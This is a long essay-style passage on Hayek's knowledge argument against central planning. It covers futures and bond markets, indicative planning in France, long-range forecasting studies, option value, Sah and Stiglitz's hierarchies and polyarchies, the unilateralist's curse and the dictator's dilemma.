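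This claim would fail if tacit knowledge could be codified, and often part of it has been. Inspectors can now find many flaws in welds with ultrasound instead of relying on the welder's eye. A planner can also use tacit knowledge without possessing it, by hiring the welder and leaving the work to him. The claim is therefore strongest when the planner's own decision depends on the skill, as when he has to judge which of two untried designs a good shipbuilder could actually build.

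Some knowledge also goes out of date before anyone can report it and receive an answer. If the steamer sails on Friday, a board that replies on Monday is too late. This claim would fail if a planning system could collect reports, calculate and give orders before the opportunity passed. The problem is therefore severe in shipping or fresh food, but slight for the geology of a river bed. Hayek warned that planners tend to underestimate how much changes because they look at national totals. These totals are steady because people keep making small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

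The last claim is that some of the knowledge exists only because people compete. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek observed that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they already knew the result. Similarly, a baker may not know how cheaply he could bake a loaf until a rival undercuts him and he has to find out. Until then, he couldn't tell even a planner he trusted completely. Economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods, but Hayek thought that people discover through competition which things are goods and which goods are scarce.

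The planner cannot answer this claim by collecting more information, but he might be able to set up the experiments himself. Cottrell and Cockshott propose an "innovation budget", a fixed share of the economy's labour for trying out new products and methods. Two or more agencies would divide the budget, so that an inventor whom one agency turned down could go to another. This is a reasonable answer to the view that only capitalists can experiment. However, it works by bringing back some competition, both between inventors and between the agencies that fund them. The central board also becomes less of a single planner the more freely those agencies can back projects it dislikes.

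Hayek's claim about discovery is also the hardest to test. He admitted that an observer can check whether competition has found the relevant facts only if he already knows them, in which case competition was unnecessary. The only available test is to compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. Hayek thought the history of civilisation settled that comparison in his favour, but such societies also differ in many other ways. Not everything that competitors discover is beneficial, either. A firm may find a cheaper way to make paint, and the paint may later prove poisonous. Ulrich Witt (2013) argues in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that competition in innovation has unpredictable consequences, so its benefit to the public is uncertain.

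### What Hayek grants to experts and planners

Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them well. Much of flood defence depends on this kind of knowledge. Engineers who understand tides and steel can calculate the force of a storm surge better than householders trading with one another. But they are less likely to know that a particular sluice gate sticks after a frost than the man who opens it every morning.

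Hayek had no objection to planning as such, since every firm and household does it. He also granted that central planning would be "much less formidable" if a government could draw up detailed plans for long periods and then keep to them. He doubted that it could, because even in a finished factory a manager must constantly struggle to keep costs from rising. In a 1935 essay, he wrote that nobody would want to rule out every possibility that someone might yet find a way to plan production without a large loss of output.

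In 1968 Hayek conceded that the market yields less than people could produce if all their knowledge were available at one central point, and that discovery by competition is expensive. But he thought it unfair to compare the market with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, and wanted it compared with the other methods available. Planners should be judged in the same way. Martinelli, however, says that a planner for a town of 1,000 people would have to give each of them exactly the car, or whatever else, they would have chosen in a free market. By that test any difference from the market counts as a failure, even if the townspeople were better off overall.

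### What prices leave out

Prices summarise only what affects the people who trade. Mises conceded that someone calculating the profits of a waterworks could not include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil. He thought this did little harm, because people can weigh that beauty directly, without a price. His answer is fair only when the person who decides to build the waterworks also bears the loss of the waterfall.

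Suppose the mine in Hayek's example sells tin at 100 a tonne and poisons a river, costing the farmers downstream 30 for each tonne. Economists call such a cost an *externality*. Every user of tin economises as if it cost 100, when it costs 130. The price still guides tens of thousands of people, as Hayek described, but it is too low, and none of them has any reason to suspect it. Lange argued that socialist planners would take account of such costs, but he did not explain how.

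A tax of 30 a tonne would correct the price. Canners and glassmakers could then adjust as before, without having heard of the river. The government would face a small knowledge problem, because it would have to estimate the damage, which the farmers know best and have a reason to exaggerate, but it would not have to decide who should use tin or for what. Externalities are therefore a good argument for letting an authority override some prices, but a much weaker one for letting it replace them all.

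Prices also give more weight to people with more money. Cottrell and Cockshott ask whether luxury cars are a better use of resources than simple housing just because they are more profitable. Hayek agreed that a market does not generally meet the needs most people consider more important before it meets others. He replied that the people in a market have no common ranking of needs, and that a planner would have to impose one. This reply is strong when people disagree about ends, but weak when nearly everybody agrees, as they might about keeping the sea out of London.

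### Planning inside firms

Large companies rely on central direction even though, on Hayek's argument, it wastes a lot of knowledge. Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), borrowed a description of firms as "islands of conscious power" and asked why they exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market is costly, as *Coase's theory of the firm* explains. An employer who negotiated a separate contract for every task would spend much of his time bargaining, so he pays a fixed salary instead, and the employee agrees to follow changing instructions within limits. On Coase's account, a firm stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from outside.

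Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, thought economists had underestimated how much of the economy lies inside firms. In 1991 he imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, so Simon suggested that "organizational economy" might be a better name than "market economy". Walmart alone employs about 2.1 million people, more than the population of Latvia.

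Mises had already answered part of this objection. The divisions of a company can keep useful accounts only because outside markets put prices on the steel and labour they use. The same is true of a state railway in a country with markets. If one company took over the whole economy, it would have no outside prices to use. Hayek added that even a large, highly mechanised plant depends on other firms for unexpected needs, from roof tiles to stationery.

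These replies explain how a company can calculate, but not how its head office copes with knowledge scattered among its staff. Many companies cope by decentralising. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, cites Michael Jensen and William Meckling's argument that when knowledge is costly to transfer, a company should give the decision to whoever has it, although it then has to check how that person uses it. Companies that don't do this can suffer from the problem Hayek described. In Gogoll's example, a software developer knows that a system keeps people's data for 72 hours after they delete it, while managers know who uses the system and what the law requires. The developer sees only a technical trade-off, so the managers never hear about it. The company has no internal price that would alert anyone to the problem.

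Firms are therefore good evidence against the view that central direction can't work at all. They fit better with a version of Hayek's argument in which central direction becomes more costly as an organisation grows and its circumstances change faster. That version sets no fixed size at which planning fails, and the limit will move as communication becomes cheaper. But even Walmart buys from suppliers it doesn't own and competes with other shops, so its success is weak evidence about how an economy with only one firm would work.

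### Present change and distant aims

Hayek described the economic problem of society as "mainly one of rapid adaptation" to changes in particular circumstances. The shortages and opportunities in his examples mostly last for days or months. Much of the work on a new Thames barrier will require this kind of adaptation. Over thirty years of building, suppliers will go bankrupt, steel will become more expensive and somebody will invent a better pump. An authority that fixed every delivery in 2040 would do worse than contractors who could shop around.

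The argument applies less to whether London should have a new barrier by 2070, or how high it should be. Those decisions depend partly on sea level forecasts, a kind of knowledge Hayek was willing to leave to experts. They also depend on how much today's taxpayers should give up for people who are not yet born and cannot bid for anything, and lock-keepers and shipping agents have no special knowledge of that.

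Even in the tin example, the reason for the scarcity matters when the decision is a long-term one. A canner ordering next month's tinplate doesn't need to know why tin has become scarce, but he does if he is about to build a factory that will use tin for forty years. A flooded mine may reopen by spring, while an exhausted one never will, and today's price may be the same in both cases. Mises thought that long production processes need prices most. But he had in mind today's prices for steel, coal and labour, which help an investor compare two ways of building a railway but don't show whether anyone will want to travel on it in 2070.

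Lange's strongest claims concerned these longer decisions. According to Jacek Kochanowicz, who introduced the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange thought markets could guide short-term production but gave poor signals for long-term investment. His board would therefore decide how much the country invested. Abba Lerner (1936), another socialist economist, quotes him as admitting that consumers would lose the power to decide how fast capital accumulates. A board with that power could save more or less than people would choose to, and Hayek's 1945 essay gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

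A critic has to add something to Hayek's argument to use it against a long-term planner. He could show that the success of a plan for 2070 depends on thousands of small adjustments along the way, which the planner would handle badly. Or he could show that competing firms, parties or states learn things about the distant future that a single planner would miss.

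## What anyone can know about the distant future

Hayek's shipping agent knows more than any ministry about the steamer leaving half empty on Friday, but not about the shipping trade of 2070. Few of the prices he relies on extend that far, and his knowledge of particular ships will be useless by then. The ministry doesn't know much about 2070 either. A longer horizon therefore weakens the usual case for the market without necessarily strengthening the case for the planner.

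### How far ahead prices reach

A canner can guard against a rise in the price of tin by buying a futures contract, which fixes a price now for delivery later. On the London Metal Exchange, tin contracts run fifteen months ahead and copper contracts a little over ten years. American crude oil contracts also run for about ten years, though most trading is in those that fall due fairly soon. None of these contracts extends far enough to cover the life of a factory built to last forty years.

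Bond markets extend further into the future. Britain has sold bonds due in 2073, and in 2020 Austria sold one due in 2120. A Dutch water board still pays interest to Yale University on a bond that its predecessor issued in 1648 to fund works on the river Lek. But bond prices only show how people trade money now against money later. A government can use them to decide how heavily to discount the benefits of a flood barrier, but not to predict how high the sea will be in 2120.

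Markets put a price on some very distant benefits. In Britain and Singapore many people buy a home on a long lease, and when the lease ends the home reverts to the owner of the land. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015) that buyers paid at least 10 per cent less for a hundred-year lease than for a similar home they could keep for ever. If rents stayed constant and buyers discounted them at 4 per cent a year, rents after the hundredth year would make up only 2 per cent of the price. Nearly all these buyers will be dead by then, so they must care about their heirs or expect later buyers to care about theirs.

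People not yet born cannot bid, but an owner who hopes to sell to them, directly or through later owners, has a reason to look after what they will want. This incentive works for houses and perhaps for Bagus's privately built dikes, but not for a stable climate, which nobody can own and sell.

Joseph Stiglitz thought such gaps undermined the standard defence of markets. His *Whither Socialism?* (1996) criticised economists' usual model for assuming good information, complete markets and no innovation. In that model, competition allocates resources efficiently if people can trade every good today for delivery at every future date and in every eventuality. Without those markets, firms that invest for 2050 have to guess what everyone else will do. Roemer's *An Anti-Hayekian Manifesto* explains that Stiglitz used the same point against Lange, whose planning board also relied on prices to carry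 all the necessary information.

Stiglitz's main criticism of Hayek is that prices cannot carry as much information as the tin example suggests. He and Sanford Grossman explained why in 1980. Suppose a £50,000 survey would show that a large tin mine is nearly exhausted. If the price of tin rose to the right level as soon as anyone acted on the survey, whoever paid for it could not profit from it, so nobody would pay. Prices must therefore omit some information for a while, or people would have no reason to look for it. The problem is worse for information about the distant future, because an investor who discovers that tin will run out in 2060 may have to tie up his money for decades before he profits.

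In an earlier paper, *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design* (1989), Stiglitz argued that the real strengths of a market economy are contests between rivals and the spreading of decisions among many fallible people, so his criticism of markets doesn't make him an advocate of a single planner. Boettke, a follower of Hayek, argues in *Information and Knowledge* (2002) that the Austrian school's distinctive contribution is to separate information from knowledge. Stiglitz's mine survey is information, which somebody can pay to obtain, whereas Hayek's baker learns how cheaply he can bake only because a rival forces him to find out. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing markets, because a rival's price today cannot force anyone to find out what bread will cost in 2070.

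### A plan in place of the missing markets

The British economist James Meade thought a government could provide some of the information that missing futures markets would have provided. In *The Theory of Indicative Planning* (1970), he proposed that firms and public bodies tell a central office what they expect to buy, sell and build. The office would add up the answers, look for inconsistencies and publish the results, and everyone would then revise their plans. Reisman's *Economic Planning* (2018) compares this to everybody sharing their information in the Albert Hall. Nobody has to obey an *indicative plan*, so the office that draws it up is not a single planner.

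Suppose that demand for steel will grow by 60 units over the next five years, and three steelmakers each plan to add 40 because each expects the others not to expand. With a shared plan, they would see the surplus of 60 before they built the furnaces rather than after. They would still have to decide who should cut back, and each has a reason to exaggerate its plans to deter the other two. Miller (1980), in *A Method for Determining the Appropriateness of National Planning*, added an incentive scheme to Meade's model to encourage accurate reports.

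Meade showed that an ideal indicative plan would have the same results as a full set of futures markets, but it would require people to say what they would do in every possible course of events. Ten events that may or may not happen allow 1,024 such courses, and twenty allow more than a million. Nielsen (2018), in *Indicative Planning*, adds that such planning doesn't deal with outside causes of uncertainty, such as new technology or changes in foreign trade. Dobb's planning board had the same weakness. A steelmaker planning five years ahead may worry mostly about its rivals, but over forty years it has to worry about whether builders will still want steel. Indicative plans therefore look most useful for the next few years, when real futures markets also work best.

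France made the most sustained attempt. Pierre Massé, who became head of its planning office in 1959, accepted that prices guide people well when they can react quickly. But like Dobb, he thought prices were of little use for long-term investment (Caldari, *Uncertainty and Planning*, 2024). Commissions of employers, workers, experts and civil servants prepared forecasts for each industry, and the planning office combined them into targets for the next four or five years.

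The forecasts did badly even over that short period. Growth in 1958 and 1959 fell far below the Third Plan's target after the government introduced austerity measures and France joined the Common Market, and the planners had to write an interim plan in 1960. The Fourth Plan began in 1962, the year the Algerian war ended. The return of French settlers added to inflation, and by September 1963 the government had introduced emergency measures that forced it to give up many of the plan's social objectives. The planners failed to anticipate the effects of a war and of the government's own policies, and surveying steelmakers would not have revealed them.

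Massé responded by making the next plan more flexible. He divided a plan into "ink", the aims that should stay fixed, and "pencil", the parts that planners could revise as events required. He also proposed warning indicators, so that inflation or unemployment above a set level would prompt a correction. The economist Vera Lutz, a former student of Hayek's, thought that this abandoned his whole theory, because firms can't rely on a forecast to reduce their uncertainty if planners have to keep changing it.

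Lutz also objected that independent firms facing an uncertain future will naturally make forecasts that don't fit together. Planners can get a single consistent forecast only if each industry acts as one body, which in practice means a cartel. This seems to me<br>

a stronger objection than the bad forecasts, since firms left to themselves might have forecast no better. When firms disagree about the future, some of them will be prepared for whatever happens. When they all invest on the strength of one official forecast, they all go wrong together.

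### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will come to know. Anyone who could work out today the content of a discovery due in 2060 would already have made it. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, so far as it depends on new knowledge. In 1925, for example, even the best-informed energy planner could not have included nuclear power stations in a plan for 1975, because physicists did not discover fission until 1938.

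Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible. He thought economists could predict what would happen under given conditions. People can also sometimes predict progress without knowing how it will come about. Since the 1970s the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number produced has doubled, and a planner could have relied on that trend without foreseeing any of the inventions behind it. Doing so would have been a risk, because nothing guarantees that such a trend will continue.

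The argument applies to firms as much as to governments, since no firm in 1925 knew about fission. To make it an argument for competition, a critic has to add that competitors will try a wider range of things than a planner would, so one of them is more likely to be ready when the discovery comes.

Assadi points readers to the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman if they doubt that humanity could know enough to choose its future. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), Friedman argues that solving social problems through policy requires four kinds of knowledge: which problems are real and serious, what causes them, which measures would work, and what drawbacks those measures would have, including side effects. Most of this depends on predicting how people will behave. People act on their own interpretation of their situation, and their ideas differ in ways that an outsider can't easily see. If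 a government offers grants for flood-proofing, one household may take the offer as a warning and move away, while its neighbour concludes that the state will always look after it.

Friedman applies this argument to voters as well as experts, so it is not a defence of elections. He would rather give people more opportunity to leave arrangements that don't suit them, because it is easier to notice that your own life is going badly than to predict how a policy will affect millions of others. His argument is strong against plans that depend on how people will think in fifty years, but weaker against plans that depend mainly on physics. He also does not measure how bad social predictions are.

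### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little evidence on how well people can forecast the distant future. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for such evidence on behalf of a large charitable funder and concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many are too vague to check. One from 1964, for example, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and few studies compared their results with those of a simple method such as extending the existing trend. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent forecasting exercises later checked the forecasts.

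Some of the forecasts he lists were precise and fairly accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. But both quantities change slowly, and a few hand-picked successes don't show that forecasters are generally this accurate.

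The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run much more careful tests, but most of the questions in his best-known tournament concerned the next one to six months. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the main exception. It revisits forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and another 34 made in 1997. Each forecaster estimated the chance that various countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away.

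Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The last column of the table shows the score for using the true average rate of change as the forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

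| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In 25-year forecasts, experts on nuclear weapons gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than other well-educated people, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with each extra year for borders as for nuclear weapons. So some people can foresee some political events decades ahead, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee it.

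This is a favourable test, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and, as they admit, asked easy questions about a calm period. All the successes on nuclear weapons come from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts also gave a lower chance of nuclear war than the non-experts did, and scored better because no such war occurred.

Tetlock and colleagues' results on combined forecasts are the most useful for the dispute between Hayek and the planners. An average of many people's forecasts beat most of the individual forecasters, and the gain was largest at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed for cases where each forecaster holds different information, did better than the simple average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters had specialised knowledge about the nearer future, while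 their disagreements about the distant future were mostly random error. If they are right, people have less scattered knowledge to collect about the more distant future, and a planner loses less by failing to collect it. However, the difference between the two methods was small, and the study covered only two subjects.

Some forecasting errors have nothing to do with scattered knowledge, and a planning office could correct them with simple arithmetic. If a country has a 20 per cent chance of losing territory in five years, and the risk stays the same, it has a 67 per cent chance of losing some in twenty-five, because 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Forecasters tended to raise their estimates by less than this.

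### Committing now or keeping options open

A planner who can't predict which project will succeed may be able to wait and find out. Suppose one of two technologies will be worth 100 and the other nothing, and nobody knows which. Backing one now yields 50 on average. Testing both at a cost of 10 each, then scaling up the winner, yields 100 − 20 = 80. The extra 30 is the *option value* of not committing too early.

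This depends on how accurate and how quick the tests are. If they identify the winner only 70 per cent of the time, the expected yield falls to 50 and the tests add nothing. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, perfect tests are worthwhile only if they delay the project by less than about nine years. A new kind of pump may meet both conditions, but a new material that has to survive sixty years in salt water may not, because the only conclusive test takes sixty years.

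A single planner can run both tests as well as two rival firms can. In this example it could do better if it is certain that exactly one technology works, since it would then need to test only one and would end up with 90. The dispute is therefore about whether the planner will pay for tests. Officials who have publicly backed one technology have little to gain from a trial that might prove them wrong, and if they refuse to pay for it, nobody else can.

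Competing firms don't always test both either. Suppose everyone thinks the first technology has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and two firms share the 100 if both choose it. Each then expects 35 from the first technology and only 30 from having the second to itself, so both choose the first, and three times in ten the country ends up with nothing. A planner could have told one firm to try the second technology.

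But the firms would choose different technologies if one thought the odds were even. It would expect 25 from sharing the first technology and 50 from having the second to itself, so it would choose the second. Competition produces variety here because people disagree and can act on their disagreement without anyone's permission. A planner has to create variety deliberately, as China's leaders have sometimes done by letting different places try different policies.

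### Which aims need local knowledge

How much a planner needs to know depends on the task. Asteroid detection requires almost no local knowledge. In December 2004 astronomers briefly gave the asteroid Apophis a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Better observations soon ruled that out, and radar measurements in 2021 showed NASA that Apophis would not hit the Earth for at least a century. No factory manager knows anything that would improve this forecast. One competent agency could do the work for the whole world, given money and patience. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of nearby asteroids more than 140 metres across by 2020, but by then NASA had found fewer than half.

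Climate scientists estimate that each extra trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of roughly 0.3 to 0.6°C. An authority can use this estimate to set a limit on carbon emissions without knowing anything about individual factories. But how strict the limit should be also depends on the cost of cutting emissions in 2050, which depends on inventions nobody has made yet.

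Deciding who should cut emissions, and how, takes a lot of local knowledge, but the authority can leave those decisions to others. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that American power stations could emit and let them trade permits. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins (2013) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though the stations generated more electricity from coal. Many switched to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which had become cheap to transport after the government deregulated the railways. An official who ordered every station to install the same cleaning equipment would have missed that saving.

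Choosing which industries to build leaves others much less to decide, because the choice itself depends on future costs, customers and rivals. In 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, with no clause that would let either withdraw. A new British government wanted to cancel in 1964 but feared that France would sue. By the time the aircraft entered service in 1976, fuel had become far more expensive and airlines were filling large, slower jets with cheaper seats. Only the British and French national airlines bought it. The United States was also funding a supersonic airliner, but Congress had made no binding commitment to it and ended the funding in 1971, before the first prototype was finished.

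## How mistakes are found and corrected

Congress could stop funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971 because it had kept the right to change its mind, which Britain and France had signed away. That right matters more the longer a plan runs. Suppose a sound plan has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming unsound, because the climate, the technology or the people it serves have changed, and stays unsound until somebody revises it. Without revision, a ten-year plan would be unsound for an average of 2.4 years, and a fifty-year plan for about 32. A review every five years that repaired every fault would cut these figures to 1.4 and 7, saving one year of the short plan and about twenty-five years of the long one.

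Reviews can correct mistakes only if the reviewers can recognise them, which is often harder in a long-term plan. A barrier designed for a once-in-a-thousand-year surge has only about a one-in-ten chance of facing one in its first century. Until one comes, its owners have to learn from inspections, smaller surges and other barriers.

### Popper's case for small reforms

In *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that nobody can rebuild a whole society to one design and learn from the results. A "Utopian" reformer first decides what an ideal society would be and then works out how to reach it. Popper preferred the "piecemeal" reformer, who looks for the worst evils people suffer now and tackles them one institution at a time, for example with unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. If such a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and the government can change course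 fairly easily. The people who were suffering can also judge whether the reform has helped, while few people, if any, can judge a design for a whole society. Popper added that when an ideal is very distant, it may be difficult even to tell whether the last step went towards it or away from it.

His argument applies to kind rulers as well as cruel ones. A benevolent dictator needs to know whether his measures do what he intended, but authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so he seldom hears complaints. Rebuilding a society makes this problem worse. It inconveniences many people for years, so the ruler has to ignore many objections, and he will ignore the reasonable ones along with the rest. He will probably also die before he finishes, and if his successors want a different kind of society, people may have made their sacrifices for nothing.

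None of this is an argument against planning far ahead. A flood barrier is one structure with one purpose, so a government could spend thirty years on it and still be working piecemeal in Popper's sense. He objected to the breadth of Utopian plans and to the assumption that their aim will never change. Massé's method of writing part of a plan in pencil, so that it can be revised, would meet some of this objection, though Popper would have wanted the rest of the plan to be open to revision too.

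The big push is a harder case for Popper. A reformer who built one factory as a trial would see it lose money and give up, even though the full programme would have been profitable. Small trials can mislead when the parts of a plan work only together. A follower of Popper could answer that a government rarely knows in advance whether its plan is of this kind, and that a failed push across the whole economy is much harder to undo than one failed factory.

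### When one state among many goes wrong

A government that can't test a policy at home may be able to watch another country try it. Bostrom says that when one state adopts a ruinous system, the example of more successful societies helps limit the damage, as do foreign competition, invasion, emigration and imported technology.

East Germany experienced most of these. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. Most of those who stayed could still watch West German television and see how people lived there. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and people began leaving in large numbers again. The East German state ceased to exist just over a year later.

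That correction took forty years, and North Korea has so far avoided one. Its ruling family has held power since 1948, even though South Korea became far richer and a famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans. The family has done this largely by stopping people from leaving and blocking foreign broadcasts. Rival states make correction possible but don't guarantee it. Correction by invasion can also do more harm than the policy it ends.

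Bostrom accepts that these protections "would not operate in a bad singleton". Nobody could emigrate from it, and its people would have no richer neighbour to compare themselves with. Park suppressed his opponents at home, but his planners could still study Japan, whereas a singleton's planners would have no other country to study. Bostrom also thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might be "perpetually stable", in which case its mistakes could be permanent too.

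### One judge or two

The number of people who can approve a project affects how many mistakes a society makes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, several people can each approve projects independently, so an inventor turned down by one bank can try another.

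Suppose half of all projects are good, and an evaluator accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. If two evaluators judge independently and both must approve a project, they accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, they miss only the 4 per cent of good projects that both reject, but they let through 51 per cent of the bad ones. Each good project that goes ahead gains 1, and the table shows the average result per proposal for two sizes of loss from a bad one.

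| Who must approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Result if a failure costs 1 | Result if a failure costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | 0.302 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | 0.378 |

Joint approval is best when a failure loses as much as a success gains, and independent approval is best when a failure loses little. With these numbers, the two do equally well when a failure loses about 0.76. The lone evaluator comes second in both columns. Whatever the numbers, his result is exactly halfway between the other two, as long as the evaluators are equally good and make independent errors.

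A single planner does cost less than two evaluators who must agree. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) takes the expense of evaluating projects into account. In the example, the second evaluator examines only the 55 per cent of proposals that the first accepts. If a failure costs 1, her work adds 0.025 in value per proposal submitted, so it is worthwhile only if each evaluation costs less than about 0.045.

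A single planner can copy either arrangement by requiring two departments to approve a dam, or by letting either of two agencies pay for an experiment, as Cottrell and Cockshott propose. Making the evaluators independent of each other is harder. If the second evaluator owes her job to the first and always agrees with him, two evaluators do no better than one. Rival firms at least have different owners, but they can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same forecast.

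The loss from a failure also depends on how soon somebody stops the project. If early cancellation reduces the loss from 1 to 0.4, the best arrangement in the table changes from joint to independent approval. A society that abandons failures quickly can therefore risk letting more people try things. Early cancellation works for a new pump, which an engineer can replace, but not for the height of a barrier, because Londoners might discover the mistake only when water came over the top.

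Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. An extreme example shows why. Suppose good judges of people always appoint good managers, bad judges always appoint bad ones, and half of all chiefs are good judges. If one chief fills ten posts, there is a 50 per cent chance that all ten managers are bad. If ten chiefs fill one post each, the chance is 1 in 1,024. A bad chief is especially harmful to a long plan because the managers he appoints are the people who ought to notice his mistakes.

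### The unilateralist's curse

Independent approval is most dangerous when one person's mistake affects everybody and nobody can undo it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, partly for the hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits in Australia, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea for the damage to happen.

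In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that someone may take a harmful step even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. When any of several actors can take a step that affects them all, and each judges its value with some error, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. If ten actors each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

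Vetoes cause the opposite problem by blocking good proposals. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 65 per cent of the time. Requiring more signatures has the same effect in the Sah and Stiglitz example, where ten evaluators who must all agree accept only 11 per cent of good projects.

The curse is a good argument for some central control over steps such as cooling the planet with sulphate particles, which Bostrom and colleagues imagine any of twenty countries being able to do alone. But it is a weaker argument for a single decision-maker. If the ten actors let one of them decide, the chance of the harmful step falls from 65 to 10 per cent, but no lower, because nobody checks that actor's error. If they vote and require six in favour, it falls to about 1 in 6,800, though the true advantage would be smaller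 because real voters share many of their errors. In the five-actor model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

Actors who can't hold a vote can still be more cautious, because a person who is alone in wanting to act has some evidence that he is too optimistic. In one version of the model, where estimates typically miss by about 1, each of two actors should act only if he estimates the benefit at more than 0.54, and each of four only if his estimate is more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, similarly argues that people who know they are fallible will act more conservatively.

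Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, since much progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither side has counted enough cases to settle the matter. It seems sensible to require agreement for irreversible steps and let people try reversible ones on their own, but Ellsberg's case is a problem for this rule, because nobody can undo a leak, and his revealed a failure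 that the government was hiding.

### Bad news and the dictator's dilemma

Ellsberg's superiors knew how badly the war was going and kept it from the voters. A dictator may not even hear bad news. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He evidently expected cheers, but people jeered. He and his wife were executed four days later.

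*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses his fall to introduce a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe named in 1998. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on dictatorship, Wintrobe observes that a dictator cannot know whether his people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. The more they fear him, the less they criticize him, and the less he knows about how secure he is.

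Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to test this reasoning. In it, a popular ruler always hears cheers, and an unpopular ruler is more likely to hear them the more repressive he is. Suppose a ruler initially thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would hear cheers only 10 per cent of the time, hearing them should raise his estimate to 87 per cent. If an unpopular ruler would hear them 90 per cent of the time, his estimate should rise only to 43 per cent. He can then call out his security forces, which may be an unnecessary expense, or trust the cheers and risk losing power.

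However, repression also makes it easier for a ruler to call out the security forces. In the model, a very repressive ruler calls them out whatever he hears, and stays in power. A moderately repressive one may risk believing that the cheers are sincere, and is sometimes overthrown. More repression therefore doesn't always make a ruler less secure, contrary to what Wintrobe had suggested. Partly rigged elections can also help a ruler, because winning an election he might have lost is more likely to convince his opponents that he is popular.

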